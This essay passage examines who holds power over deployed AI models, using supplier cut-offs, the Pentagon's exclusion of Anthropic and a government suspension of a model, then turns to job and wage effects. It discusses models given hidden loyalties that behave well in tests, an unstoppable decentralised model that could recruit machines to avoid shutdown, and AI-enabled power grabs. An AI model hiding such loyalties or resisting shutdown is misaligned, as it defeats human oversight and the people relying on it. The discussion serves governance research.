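Whoever ran such a market could halt thousands of models without owning any of them. Control over a deployed model consists of several powers, which different organisations may hold. A company may have the weights while its customer writes the instructions, and a government may be able to order either to stop.

### Five powers over a deployed model

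| Power | A model that its maker serves | A company's own learning loop on a rented model | Open weights on the user's own machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holding the weights | The maker | The maker; the company holds its tests, records and practice environments | Anyone who has downloaded them |
| Setting the instructions | The maker sets general rules, and the customer adds its own within them | The same | The user |
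| Updating the model | The maker | The maker for the model, the company for the loop | The user, for that copy |
| Seeing how people use it | The maker, and the customer for its own users | The company and the maker | The user |
| Refusing service | The maker | The maker, but the company can take its loop to another model | Nobody from a distance |

Instructions come in layers. The maker trains the model to follow general rules, such as refusing to help with weapons. A company that deploys the model, such as a hotel chain, then adds a system prompt, a text the model reads before each conversation. The hotel chain's prompt might tell the model to be formal and never to discuss other guests. The chain can narrow what the model does but cannot remove the maker's rules. With open weights, the user can rewrite the system prompt and train the model to stop following the maker's rules.

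If the owner of an open model runs it on rented machines, the cloud company can close the account. But the owner still has the model file and can take it to another host.

Retiring old models is the most common way makers use their power to update. OpenAI gave six months' notice that 11 December 2026 would be the last day for GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and o3. A customer that moves from GPT-5 mini to the replacement OpenAI recommends will pay four times as much for input, according to TecAdmin's *GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and o3 Shutdown on 11 Dec 2026* (2026). Google instead redirects requests for two old Gemini models to newer ones from 1 December, according to TecAdmin's *AI Model Retirements 2026–2027* (2026), so a customer's software keeps working but its answers and costs change.

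Individual users have even less say. OpenAI plans to remove GPT-5.6 from ChatGPT on 23 December, because retiring old models frees computing power for new ones. Subscribers who object can cancel, but they have no way to keep the model. TechRadar's *ChatGPT-5.6 fans mourn model’s demise as OpenAI confirms retirement date* (2026) quotes subscribers who call it the last great writing model and the only one they can use for security research.

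### OpenAI's plan to cut off Cursor

SpaceX, which had taken over Elon Musk's AI company xAI in February 2026, completed its $60 billion purchase of Cursor on 14 August. Two weeks later OpenAI told SpaceX that it intended to stop supplying Cursor with models. OpenAI's *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* gives 12 November as the proposed last day. Until then Cursor could use OpenAI's existing models but would get no new ones.

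OpenAI's authority came from a private contract, which gave it a limited time to cancel if Cursor's ownership changed. It did not need approval from a court or regulator. OpenAI said it could not trust SpaceX to respect its terms, because Twitter had broken a contract with OpenAI after Musk bought Twitter, and Musk had admitted under oath that xAI had distilled OpenAI's models. These are serious grounds, but OpenAI also competes with xAI, and outsiders cannot easily tell how much that rivalry influenced the decision.

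Cursor was well placed to cope with losing OpenAI's models, whereas a small firm with one supplier might have had to close. Its chief executive, Michael Truell, said that OpenAI's models served about 5% of Cursor's traffic, according to IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI to End Cursor Access to Its AI Models*. He also said that Cursor had trusted OpenAI's platform to be "neutral infrastructure". Engadget's *OpenAI will pull its models from Cursor due to SpaceXAI acquisition* (2026) reports that Anthropic promised to keep adding computing power for Claude in Cursor. Cursor also had Grok 4.5 and Composer, which was built on an open base that OpenAI could not withdraw. *OpenAI to stop supplying models to Cursor after SpaceX acquisition* (Constantin, 2026) says that Cursor had built Grok 4.5 with SpaceX's AI division in July.

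OpenAI extended Cursor's access past the deadline instead of cutting it off, and on 2 December it announced a new agreement with SpaceX. The Standard's *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models* (2026) reports that Cursor, now called Grok Build, will offer the GPT-6 family, including Astra. The agreement contains stronger protections on how SpaceX may use the models and their outputs. OpenAI's power to refuse service seems to have given it leverage over the terms of use.

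Anthropic had used the same power in 2025. In June it restricted access to Claude for Windsurf, a coding tool, amid reports that OpenAI might buy the company, and two months later it revoked OpenAI's own access. AI Central's *Access Revoked* links both decisions to a contract term that forbids Anthropic's customers from building competing systems. Each of the three customers was a rival, had been bought by one, or was reported to be a takeover target for one. Companies that buy AI from a competitor therefore have the most reason to keep a replacement ready.

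### The Defense Department's exclusion of Anthropic

Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the US Defense Department in July 2025. The department later asked to be allowed "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic objected to two uses, mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, and negotiations failed. On 3 March 2026 Pete Hegseth, who heads the department, formally designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk. He had announced the decision four days earlier, as MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement* notes. The designation bars Anthropic's products from the department's systems and from contractors' work for the department.

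Hegseth used two laws to designate Anthropic a supply chain risk, and Anthropic challenged the designation under each law in a different court. In August a federal court in California ruled that the designation under 10 U.S.C. § 3252 was invalid and that the government had unconstitutionally retaliated against Anthropic for speaking publicly about AI policy. On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the designation under the other law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026) reports that Judges Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao were in the majority and Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented.

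The majority treated a supplier's ordinary powers over its model as a possible danger to the customer. The government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate the official version of Claude after deployment. But according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), the judges thought it was enough that Anthropic had trained the model and could in theory send updates. They also considered evidence that Claude had declined to answer researchers' questions at one agency and that Anthropic had said a possible operation would breach its terms. The department feared that people might die if a model refused to cooperate during a mission.

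Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the majority required only a reasonable concern about risk and did not ask whether Anthropic meant harm. Henderson thought the law required malicious intent. On the majority's reasoning, almost any company that trains and updates a model for the government could pose such a risk. An agency could reduce that risk by holding the weights and deciding for itself when to install updates, though a model it had not trained might still refuse a task.

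In October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to reconsider the ruling, arguing that it exposed American companies to punishment for refusing the department's demands (Varona, 2026, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). Seventeen former national security officials supported the request and warned that AI companies would hesitate to set safeguards the department might dislike. The request was still pending on 18 November, when the administration urged the court to reject it (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*).

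Anthropic decided what Claude could be used for, and the department refused to use it on those terms. The designation gave every contractor that wanted to work for the department a reason to use another model, which made the two limits expensive for Anthropic. It did not give the department a version of Claude without those limits.

### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

In June 2026 the government used a different power, export controls, against the same company. Anthropic had just released Claude Fable 5 to the public, along with the restricted Mythos 5. On 12 June it received a directive to suspend access to both models for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company had to disable the models for all customers to be sure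 of complying.

The US directive specified who must lose access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic decided that it could comply only by cutting off every user. A supplier that doesn't know its users' nationality has few other choices. CADE Project's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* (2026) points out that the directive did not itself order a general shutdown. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) advises AI companies and their customers to consider whether they need to check users' nationality in future.

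The government did not explain the danger in its letter. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a jailbreak, a way round the model's safeguards, in which a user asked Fable to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. The company replied that other public models could find the same flaws without a jailbreak. This account comes from Anthropic, which wanted the model restored. If it is right, the government withdrew a model deployed to hundreds of millions of people because of a capability they already had through other public models.

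The Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June, after Anthropic agreed to a set of security commitments (The Next Web, *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*). Fable returned the next day. The government also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners, according to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026). Officials thus influenced the release of two companies' leading models without a law written for that purpose. Anthropic thinks a government should be able to block unsafe deployments, but through a legal process that is transparent, fair and based on technical facts.

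The directive worked within hours because Anthropic ran the model and held its weights. If Fable had been open-weight, the government could have forbidden Anthropic to distribute it, but copies already abroad would have kept working. People disagree about whether this is a reason for or against central control, depending on whether they fear dangerous models or governments.

### How central control could help someone seize power

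Claude's refusals worried the Defense Department, but refusals can also protect a country from its own leaders. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, argues that advanced AI could let a very small group take control of a state. The report, published by the research organisation Forethought, is mainly about future systems that could replace soldiers, officials and engineers.

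Anyone who seizes power today needs many people to cooperate, including soldiers who follow orders and civil servants who keep the government running. A coup in Moscow in August 1991 collapsed partly because troops would not storm the Russian parliament building. If AI systems did the work of soldiers and civil servants and obeyed whoever was in charge, plotters would no longer need those people's consent.

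Suppose each person a plot depends on has a 1% chance of refusing to help or exposing it, independently of the others. If the plot needs 1,000 people, the chance that nobody refuses or exposes it is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.004%. If it needs ten, the chance is about 90%. The true figures would differ because real plotters choose loyal helpers and people often wait to see what others do, but the risk of refusal or exposure would still fall sharply as the plot needed fewer people.

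Davidson and colleagues also fear hidden loyalties. Someone with enough influence over a model's training might make it serve one person or group while it behaved normally in tests. If an army and several ministries then adopted the model, they would be relying on a system loyal to somebody else. Ordinary users might never notice, because the model could behave well until its loyalty mattered.

Their other concern is that a few people might have exclusive access to models far better than anyone else's at planning, cyberattacks, persuasion or designing weapons. The danger would be greatest if one developer were far ahead, or if a developer's leaders could use the best model in secret.

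Under Dean's design, the public would use small distilled models, while a few people inside the company could use the large one. Whoever controlled the large model's training could influence every model derived from it, and hourly updates would leave outsiders little time to notice a change. Neither Dean nor Shazeer proposed giving anyone this kind of unchecked authority, but the architecture would allow it unless the owner's rules prevented it.

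A central model also offers a defence that separate models lack. If its developer trained it well to refuse to help anyone seize power illegally, the refusal would apply wherever people used it. Inspectors would also have one training process to watch instead of thousands. These protections last only while the people who can change the model want to keep them. With separate models, a plotter would have to corrupt or outmatch several systems, which is harder unless the systems inherit a hidden loyalty from a shared base model, as they can inherit accidental faults.

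The evidence for this argument is indirect, because no one has carried out a coup with AI in place of an army, and current systems could not run a state. Davidson and colleagues reason from how coups have succeeded and failed, and from what future AI might be able to do. Their weakest assumption may be that AI would replace so many people before institutions responded. But in the dispute over Claude, a government has already objected to a supplier keeping the right to refuse. The phrase "all lawful uses" would exclude a coup, but someone has to decide at the time what is lawful, and in a crisis that might be the person giving the order.

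### Capabilities that nobody can take back

Wide distribution weakens exclusive access by giving similar capabilities to everyone, including people who would use them to do harm. Someone who has a model's full weights can train away its safeguards and share the altered version. The developer cannot recall the weights, even if the model turns out to give useful help with biological weapons.

Publishing a model's weights is also irreversible, while a developer that keeps a model closed can still publish it later. That is a reason to wait when nobody is sure how dangerous the model is. But waiting does not keep a capability rare for long if other developers will soon publish something similar. Open models are about four months behind closed ones on Epoch's measure, so a cautious developer might gain only a few months for hospitals and power companies to repair their weaknesses.

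Kryś and colleagues recommend asking what a decentralised model would add to existing risks. If such models stay well behind the leading ones, and people can develop defences in the meantime, governments may not need to intervene. They also warn that governments could lose sight of who is training powerful models. Some rules apply only to training runs that use more than a certain amount of computation, and a developer could avoid notice by dividing a run among several cloud companies. The machines that trained INTELLECT-1 exchanged updates only once every 38 minutes, so a cloud company looking for constant traffic between data centres might not have recognised a shared run.

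Under Protocol Learning, many parties would train and run a model together, and nobody could turn the whole model off. Long (2024), who works at Pluralis, the company behind Protocol Learning, considers this the most serious long-term risk of his own proposal in *Protocol Learning, Decentralized Frontier Risk and the No-Off Problem*. The system divides a model into slices among its contributors' machines. Contributors would own shares in proportion to the computation they supplied, and people could use the model only through the network.

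Suppose the model has 100 slices, and 20 machines hold each one, so 2,000 machines take part. The model works as long as at least one machine survives for every slice. If each machine independently leaves with probability *x*, all at the same time, the chance that the model stops is

1 − (1 − x²⁰)¹⁰⁰.

| Chance that each machine leaves | Chance that the model stops |
|---|---|
| 50% | About 0.01% |
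| 80% | About 69% |
| 90% | Almost 100% |

Even if half the contributors withdrew in alarm, the model would almost certainly keep working. If contributors left over several days, those remaining could copy the missing slices to new machines, and the model might keep running after nearly all the original ones had gone.

A voluntary shutdown is less likely because contributors earn income from the model, and the more useful it is, the more they lose by leaving. A shutdown would also require newcomers to turn down the chance to replace them. Long adds that a persuasive model might recruit machines itself, even without being conscious or having aims of its own.

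Outsiders might be able to sabotage a dangerous training run. In one version of Long's scheme, contributors deposit money and lose it if a random check finds that their work is wrong. A government could join repeatedly, submit bad updates and accept the losses. This would fail if the network could verify every contribution with little computation, and the remaining option might be to disrupt the network's physical communications. Sabotaging training would also not stop a model that was already trained and in use.

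Long nevertheless believes Protocol Learning would reduce the overall risk. Everyone would know the training data and methods, and nobody could take the weights away and remove the safeguards, because changes would need the agreement of many participants. Smaller countries could own part of a leading model without building their own. He thinks a network of paid contributors could outgrow any single company. Bitcoin mining used about 17 gigawatts in 2022, roughly 70 times the power needed for the 350,000 chips Meta planned to buy by the end of 2024.

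That comparison shows how much hardware people will assemble for money, but Bitcoin's machines cannot train language models, and companies' data centres have grown since 2024. Long concedes that large companies could contribute their own clusters. Because ownership depends on the computation contributed, a few of them might acquire most of the model and much of the control over it. His design requires protection against theft of the weights, but he leaves the technical details to later work. Without that protection, the model would have the risks of open weights as well as the no-off problem.

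### One Western project or several

In *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), Davidson and Hadshar weigh some of these dangers against each other. They ask whether the United States and its allies should merge their efforts to build artificial general intelligence, and compare a single project with separate ones mainly on racing, security and the concentration of power.

A single project would end the race between Western companies, which could leave it more time for safety work. But it might alarm China and intensify the race between countries. Governments could give one project strong protection against spies and thieves, whereas several companies offer more targets. A single project would be a more valuable target, though, and a merger might speed up the work before its security was ready. Hadshar and Davidson find it hard to tell whether a single project would reduce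 racing or improve security overall.

They are more confident that a merger would concentrate power. Several companies can expose one another's misconduct, and a customer or government agency that distrusts one can turn to another. With a single project, most outside checks would have to come from the state that sponsored it. They therefore lean against centralisation, though with considerable uncertainty, and think it more useful to improve the governance of whichever arrangement emerges.

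The essay covers who develops the most advanced systems but not who controls them once they are deployed. One project could give its models to many independent operators, and several developers could sell theirs through one cloud company. But an operator that received a finished model from a single project would depend on that project for the next version unless it could train one itself.

### How people could lose influence without a coup

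Having several competing AI systems may not be enough to keep people in control. Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that people could lose influence through many small decisions, each sensible for the person or organisation making it, even if nobody planned this and no AI system rebelled.

Economies, governments and cultures serve people partly because they depend on them. Companies need workers and customers, governments need taxpayers and soldiers, and ideas spread through people who repeat them. If AI systems took over these roles, the institutions would have less reason to respond to human wishes. A government that got most of its revenue from AI companies might be able to neglect its citizens, as some oil states can.

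Suppose 500 hotel chains each own their AI model outright, so every owner holds all the powers in the table at the start of this section. One chain lets its model set prices without waiting for a manager, and its profits rise, so the others follow. Later, the models also choose suppliers, handle complaints and advise the board. Each owner can still switch its model off, but doing so might ruin the company, because it would then be slower than its 499 competitors and have few employees left who understood the business.

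Kulveit and colleagues think such losses could reinforce one another. Companies that relied on AI could use their wealth to influence laws, and governments that relied on AI could become less willing to restrain those companies. Culture would offer less resistance if people increasingly got their opinions from AI systems that adapted to whatever held their attention.

Kryś and colleagues cite this work when they suggest that wider access to AI could protect people from economic and political disempowerment. Wider ownership would help if people lost influence because a few companies held the models. It would help less against the pressure the hotel chains put on one another, because that pressure might grow with the number of competitors.

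The argument describes a mechanism without estimating how fast or how far it would go. People might keep their influence by owning the companies that use AI, by voting for rules that apply to every competitor, or by having AI systems represent their interests. Kulveit and colleagues would reply that each of these depends on institutions that would by then depend less on people. The main question is whether legal rights and ownership can remain effective once machines do most of the work that used to give people bargaining power.

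### Ways to limit these powers under either design

Some remedies would divide or restrict the powers without requiring a choice between one central model and many separate ones.

Updates to a deployed model are safer when more than one party must approve them. In May 2025, after xAI's chatbot Grok began to mention "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations, xAI said that someone had changed Grok's system prompt without authorisation, and promised to prevent employees from doing so without review. Such a rule protects against a rogue employee, but the company's leaders can suspend it. A stronger rule would require a separate organisation to approve important updates, or let each large customer test a version before installing it. Contracts can already provide for either. The closest legal rule is in the EU's AI Act, which will require a new assessment of a high-risk system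 after a substantial change, although the provider can often do this itself.

Outside audits limit what a supplier can secretly do through training and updates. Before Fable's launch, Anthropic let the US government, the UK's AI Security Institute and private organisations spend thousands of hours testing the safeguards. The US government still suspended the model because of a bypass it learned about later. Audits would give suppliers and their customers more certainty if everyone knew in advance which findings would justify a suspension. Auditors looking for hidden loyalties would also need access to the training data and the records of who changed what, since a model with such loyalties could pass behavioural tests. Much of this testing is voluntary, but the AI Act lets the European Commission evaluate general-purpose models and require a provider to restrict or withdraw one.

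Publishing a model's instructions makes it harder for a supplier to serve one person's interests while claiming to serve everyone's. OpenAI publishes its Model Spec and Anthropic publishes a constitution for Claude, so readers can compare these texts with what the models do. Readers cannot see the private system prompts that customers add, and Anthropic states that some specialised models fall outside its constitution. A developer could also publish good instructions for a model that has a hidden loyalty. A California law requires large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks, but not the full instructions behind each model.

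Data portability weakens the power to refuse service, because a customer that can take its records elsewhere loses less if it is cut off. In practice, a customer also needs it to pass Nadella's replacement test. European data protection law gives people the right to receive, in machine-readable form, the personal data they have supplied. The EU's Data Act, which has applied since September 2025, generally requires cloud providers to let business customers switch with no more than two months' notice. From January 2027, it also bans switching charges. Neither law gives a customer the weights of a closed model, so a hotel chain that switched would still have to repeat its fine-tuning.

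A guarantee of access would more directly limit a supplier's power to refuse service. Companies now mostly depend on their contracts, which may provide only a few weeks' notice. OpenAI gave Cursor 76 days' notice, the most their contract provided for. Electricity and telephone companies in many countries have a duty to serve the public, and competition law occasionally forces a dominant company to supply a rival, but no general duty of this kind covers advanced AI models. An unconditional duty would be dangerous, since a supplier must be able to stop someone who is planning an attack. A workable duty would list the grounds for refusal, require notice except in emergencies and let the customer appeal to someone other than the supplier.

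Davidson and colleagues want wider access for a different reason, to help detect an attempt to seize power. If a president's office had the most capable models, they argue, parliament, the courts and independent watchdogs should have them too. Guaranteeing this would limit exclusive access within a government, even if a single company supplied the models.

Under public ownership, a public body would hold the weights and decide on updates. In September 2025 two Swiss federal universities and the national supercomputing centre released Apertus, a language model with open weights and documented training data. Because anyone may download it, the Swiss state cannot cut off its users or recall the model. A public body that kept its weights closed could withdraw a dangerous model, but the government behind it would hold the powers that Davidson and colleagues fear in the hands of a few people. A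 country that chose this arrangement would need an owner that ministers could not dismiss at will, and at least one other supplier for the courts, the press and the opposition.

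## What each arrangement does to jobs and wages

Kulveit and colleagues warn that people could lose influence if AI took over their work. Either a central learner or many separate learners could cause this, but at different speeds and to the benefit of different owners.

### Learning a job once

An experienced receptionist is expensive to replace because the new one has to learn the job. This protects each worker, since an employer replacing a hundred receptionists has to pay for the training a hundred times. A central learner removes that protection for the whole occupation, because once it can do the job, every copy can do it, as in Patel's automated firm.

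AI systems that learn separately must each be taught a job, even if another firm's system can already do it. Suppose 1,000 firms want an AI for the same job, and a specialist team needs six months at each firm to teach it. Fifty teams would finish 100 firms a year, so the last firms would wait ten years, which gives their staff time to retrain or retire. A central supplier could release the finished model to all 1,000 firms on the same day. Each firm would still need time to connect it to its software, change its procedures and perhaps satisfy a regulator.

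The two designs also differ in the cost of teaching the AI a job. Suppose a central supplier spends $100 million training its model for the job, while in the distributed design each of the 1,000 firms spends $5 million training its own. If every firm has 1,000 such posts, training costs $100 a post in the central design and $5,000 a post in the distributed one. Running the AI costs $10,000 a year per post, and the worker it would replace earns $60,000. Both designs save money in the first year, so at firms of this size the architecture mainly affects how soon the jobs disappear.

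The cost of teaching a separate AI matters more at small firms. If a firm with ten posts spent $5 million on its own AI, it would pay $500,000 per post, or $50,000 a year over ten years. With the running cost added, that equals the worker's annual wage, so the firm would gain nothing by replacing anyone. A central supplier could serve the same firm at little extra cost. Separate learning would therefore protect jobs at small employers, unless open models or distillation made it much cheaper for each firm to teach its own AI.

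### Who gets the saving

The price an employer pays for the AI depends on how many suppliers offer one. A sole supplier can charge just under the wage of the worker it would replace, say $59,000 a year. Competition would push the price towards the running cost, say to $11,000.

| Per post, per year | Sole supplier | Competing suppliers |
|---|---|---|
| Price of the AI | $59,000 | $11,000 |
| Supplier's margin over the running cost | $49,000 | $1,000 |
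| Employer's saving on a $60,000 wage | $1,000 | $49,000 |
| Wage below which the worker is cheaper | $59,000 | $11,000 |

Across a million posts, the sole supplier would make $49 billion a year and recover the cost of learning the job in less than a day. If suppliers compete, most of that money goes to employers, who pass some of it on to customers if they compete on price. But competition between suppliers is worse for a worker whom the AI can fully replace. She would have to work for less than $11,000 to keep her job, while a small pay cut would be enough if there were only one supplier.

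A firm with its own learner doesn't pay a supplier's margin. Once the firm has taught the AI the job, using it costs $10,000 a year per post, so the firm's staff are in much the same position as under competition. Nadella's learning loop would make a company less dependent on its AI supplier, but its staff would be no harder to replace.

The example assumes that the AI does the whole job as well as a person, that customers don't mind dealing with it, that the sole supplier knows what each employer pays its staff, and that no open model limits what the supplier can charge. Whether a supplier could remain the only one in the market depends on how long the lead it gains from pooled experience lasts. The example also keeps the number of posts fixed. If cheaper service brought in more guests, hotels might hire more people for work the AI could not do. If the AI did only part of a receptionist's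 job, each receptionist could serve more guests, and employment could rise or fall depending on how much demand grew.

### AI as a colleague or only as an adviser

Ide and Talamàs (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy*, examine what happens to everyone's wages when firms can reorganise around AI. In their model, people differ in their knowledge, *z*, which is the share of problems they can solve. Someone who works alone produces *z* units of output. In a larger firm, workers try each problem first and take the ones they cannot solve to an adviser. Each request uses a fraction *h* of the adviser's time, so one adviser can support

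n = 1 / (h × (1 − z))

workers. If the workers can solve 60% of problems and *h* is 0.5, an adviser can support five of them. With an adviser who can solve 90%, the team produces 5 × 0.9 = 4.5 units, while the same six people would produce 3.9 if each worked alone.

In the model, AI turns computing power into any number of agents with identical knowledge, much as a central learner could. An autonomous agent can do the work or advise, while a non-autonomous one can only advise. The table shows the wages the model's equations give when knowledge is spread evenly across the population and *h* is 0.5, the assumptions Ide and Talamàs use in their illustrations.

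| Share of problems the person can solve | No AI | Autonomous AI that solves 42.5% | Autonomous AI that solves 85% | Advice-only AI that solves 85% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.36 | 0.27 | 0.43 | 0.85 |
| 85% | 1.00 | 1.48 | 0.85 | 0.91 |
| All | 1.58 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 1.24 |

The weaker autonomous AI competes with the least knowledgeable workers and draws the best advisers away from them to supervise AI agents. The stronger autonomous AI gives beginners cheap advice but undercuts experts whose knowledge it matches. Beginners do best with an AI that only advises, since it does not compete for their work and its advice costs almost nothing. But total output is lower with an advice-only AI, because some computing power goes unused.

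Ide and Talamàs use this distinction to explain findings that seem to conflict. An AI assistant at one large company's customer support centre greatly helped less skilled staff but made little difference to experienced ones. Another study found that employers advertised fewer entry-level office jobs and more executive ones after ChatGPT appeared. The support centre's assistant only gave advice, whereas the employers in the second study may have expected AI to do the junior office work itself.

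The model's assumptions about ownership favour users. Every firm can use the AI on equal terms, and the owners of computing power rent it to the highest bidder. The rent for an autonomous agent settles at what that agent could produce alone, and nobody charges extra for the knowledge inside it. The model has only one AI because customers switch to the best one available, and weaker AIs survive only if they need much less computing power. A real monopolist could charge more and keep some of the gains that the table shows going to beginners and top experts. It could also decide whether to sell an autonomous agent or one that only advises.

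The model also assumes there is always more work than people and AI agents can do, which rules out unemployment. In an extension where computing power exceeds the available work, everyone who knows less than the AI becomes unemployed. The model does not cover AI agents that have each learned something different, as they would in a distributed design.

### Wages tied to the cost of computing

Restrepo (2025), in *We Won’t be Missed*, looks further ahead, to an economy in which computers can do every kind of valuable work if they have enough computing power. Pascual Restrepo is an economist at Yale and sits on Anthropic's Economic Advisory Council. In his model, the amount of any kind of work is

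X = L + Q/α

where L is human labour, Q is the computing power used for that work, and α is the computing power needed to replace one unit of labour. Once AI does a person's most computing-intensive kind of work, that person's wage becomes A × α, where A is what a unit of computing power earns. If replacing a receptionist for a year takes 1,000 units, and each unit could earn $10 elsewhere, the receptionist's wage is $10,000. No employer would pay more, because the AI could do the work for that price.

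People may keep some jobs that AI could do. Restrepo calls work "supplementary" if the economy can go on growing without more of it, and hospitality is one of his examples. A society might prefer to use its computers for fusion research and leave hotel reception work to people. But those people would earn less than the cost of replacing them, since otherwise someone would automate the work.

As computing power grows, output grows with it but wages stay tied to the cost of replacing workers, so labour's share of income falls towards zero. Workers as a group need not become poorer, however. Restrepo argues that a small group of them could always set up a zone without AI and produce what they did before, so their total wages outside the zone must be at least as high. The argument fails if the group also needs scarce land or energy, because it would have to compete with the AI economy for them.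 Restrepo expects AI to expand the supply of both. Even when total wages rise, workers in some occupations can lose heavily.

How suddenly workers lose out depends on what limits automation. If computing power is scarce, workers move gradually from one task to another. If AI lacks a method for doing some tasks, an occupation's wages can drop at once when AI learns the last of them. A central learner makes a sudden drop more likely, because a method that works in one place is immediately available everywhere, though limited computing power might still slow its spread. On Restrepo's figures, all the world's computers perform about 10²¹ operations a second, roughly equal to 1,000 to 100,000 human brains. This is only a rough guide, since an AI may need much less computing power than a whole brain to do a particular job.

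Restrepo assumes competitive markets, in which the owners of computing power earn what it adds to output, but he does not say who they are. If there are only a few owners, they receive nearly all the income. He suggests taxing them to pay for a universal income, or treating computing power as a public resource, like land, and sharing its returns. Wages could stay higher under a monopolist that charged more than the computing cost, as they do under the sole supplier in the hotel example.

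### What workers can bargain for

In *The Turing Trap*, Brynjolfsson (2022) assumes that someone other than the workers controls the technology. He argues that workers lose economic and political bargaining power as machines become better substitutes for them. If AI instead helps people do things they could not do before, workers keep enough power to insist on a share of the gains. He adds in the abstract, reproduced in *Income Inequality, Cause and Cure* (2022), that technologists, executives and policymakers have too much incentive to automate.

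In bargaining theory, a substitute can lower pay even if nobody buys it. In John Nash's solution, which *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026) applies to people and AI systems, two parties choose the agreement that maximises the product of their gains, each measured against what that party would get without a deal. Suppose a receptionist's work is worth $80,000 a year to a hotel, and her next-best job pays $40,000. If the hotel has no other way to fill the post, they agree on $60,000, the wage *w* that maximises (w − 40,000) × (80,000 − w).

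Now suppose the hotel could rent an AI for *p* dollars a year. Without a deal it would still gain 80,000 − p, so they maximise (w − 40,000) × (p − w), and the wage becomes

w = (40,000 + p) / 2.

If the hotel can buy an AI for $59,000, her pay falls to $49,500, but she keeps her job. A sole supplier would have to charge less than $40,000, the lowest wage she would accept, to sell its AI. It could charge the earlier price of just under $60,000 only if her pay could not fall, for example because of a union agreement. Good alternatives therefore limit how much workers can lose, but a central learner that mastered many occupations at once would take away those alternatives too.

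*In Defense of the Turing Test and its Legacy* (2025) objects that AI that helps workers may not protect them. Brynjolfsson cites Amazon's reinvention of the bookshop as an example of AI that augments human work, and the paper asks whether Amazon's subcontracted workers have any bargaining power. It also doubts that anyone can know which human skills will stay useful, and says that Brynjolfsson's idea of a trap obscures the possibility of democratic control over the technology. The objection is persuasive about ownership, because workers who owned the AI that replaced them would lose their wages but receive the income from the AI.

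Workers would probably have to negotiate such a share early. *Human-AI Mutualism* draws on research into conflict to argue that a party whose power is rising cannot credibly promise to keep today's terms. By the same reasoning, an employer's promise to share future gains from AI is worth most to staff if they can still enforce it after teaching the AI their jobs.

### Who owns what a model learns from workers

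In April 2026 Meta told its US employees that it would record them at work to train AI agents. According to Fox News' *Meta tracks workers to train AI agents*, the software captures mouse movements, clicks, keystrokes and occasional screenshots in certain work applications. Meta says its models need real examples of how people use computers, such as how they choose from a drop-down menu. It says it protects sensitive content, uses the data only for training and does not show it to managers.

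Meta's employees cannot opt out of having their keystrokes and mouse clicks recorded on their work computers to train AI. TechTarget's *Meta's AI training with keystrokes* reports that Meta announced the recording after a layoff of roughly 10% of its workforce, and that some staff suspected they were training their replacements. A memo from Meta's chief technology officer, Andrew Bosworth, gave them some reason to think so. Artvoice's *Meta Is Recording Its Employees’ Keystrokes And Mouse Clicks To Train AI* quotes the memo, which describes a future in which "our agents primarily do the work" and people direct, review and improve them.

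*Meta's Worker Surveillance Tests EU Rules on AI and Labor* (Carolan, 2026) points out that Meta also hopes to sell such agents to other employers. Meta does not record its European staff because privacy law there forbids it, but an agent trained in California could still take over office work in Dublin. A central design can therefore weaken workers' bargaining position. If each workplace had to train its own AI, its staff could bargain by withholding their cooperation. With a central learner, workers who refuse to cooperate can still lose their jobs because another group has already trained the model.

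Paying the people who are recorded would help only a few of those affected. Suppose a supplier uses recordings of 1,000 receptionists to train a model that then fills a million posts, and charges $11,000 a year for each post. A 1% royalty would raise $110 million a year, which is $110,000 for each recorded receptionist if only they receive it, or $110 each if all million workers share it. Replacing lost wages would take a much larger share of the supplier's income, and a supplier facing competition would have little to give because most of the gain would have gone to employers and their customers.

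Existing law deals more with privacy than with the value of what workers know. In the United States, employers normally own the copyright in what staff write for their jobs, while staff keep their general skills and can use them at another employer. Nobody had to decide whether a worker's skill could belong to anyone else, because it could not be copied. A model trained on recordings of staff at work can now reproduce part of that skill, and the employer usually controls the recordings.

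TechTarget notes that California, Connecticut and Delaware require written notice of electronic monitoring. Notice does not give employees a right to refuse, and workplace policies often don't either. *Meta is Logging Every Keystroke of their Employees* cites Brown University, which tells users to expect only limited privacy on its devices. The same paper warns that other companies might sell recordings from such monitoring to AI developers.

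That kind of sale would extend an existing trade in more ordinary personal data. Bussewitz (2026), in *As workplace surveillance grows, experts say it's good to know the ways*, reports an investigation by three US universities into common monitoring programs. Some had sent workers' names, email addresses and other details to hundreds of outside data brokers and technology companies without clearly disclosing it. The investigation did not find any sale of recordings of how people did their jobs.

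European workers have stronger protection. Data protection law limits when a company can train AI on personal data, and regulators rarely accept an employee's consent as freely given, because she could lose her job for refusing. German courts allow an employer to log keystrokes only in exceptional cases, such as suspicion of a serious crime. The EU's AI Act requires human oversight of some uses of AI in employment. But Carolan observes that neither data protection law nor the AI Act was written for workers whose data help make their own jobs redundant, and that neither gives them a share in the resulting model.

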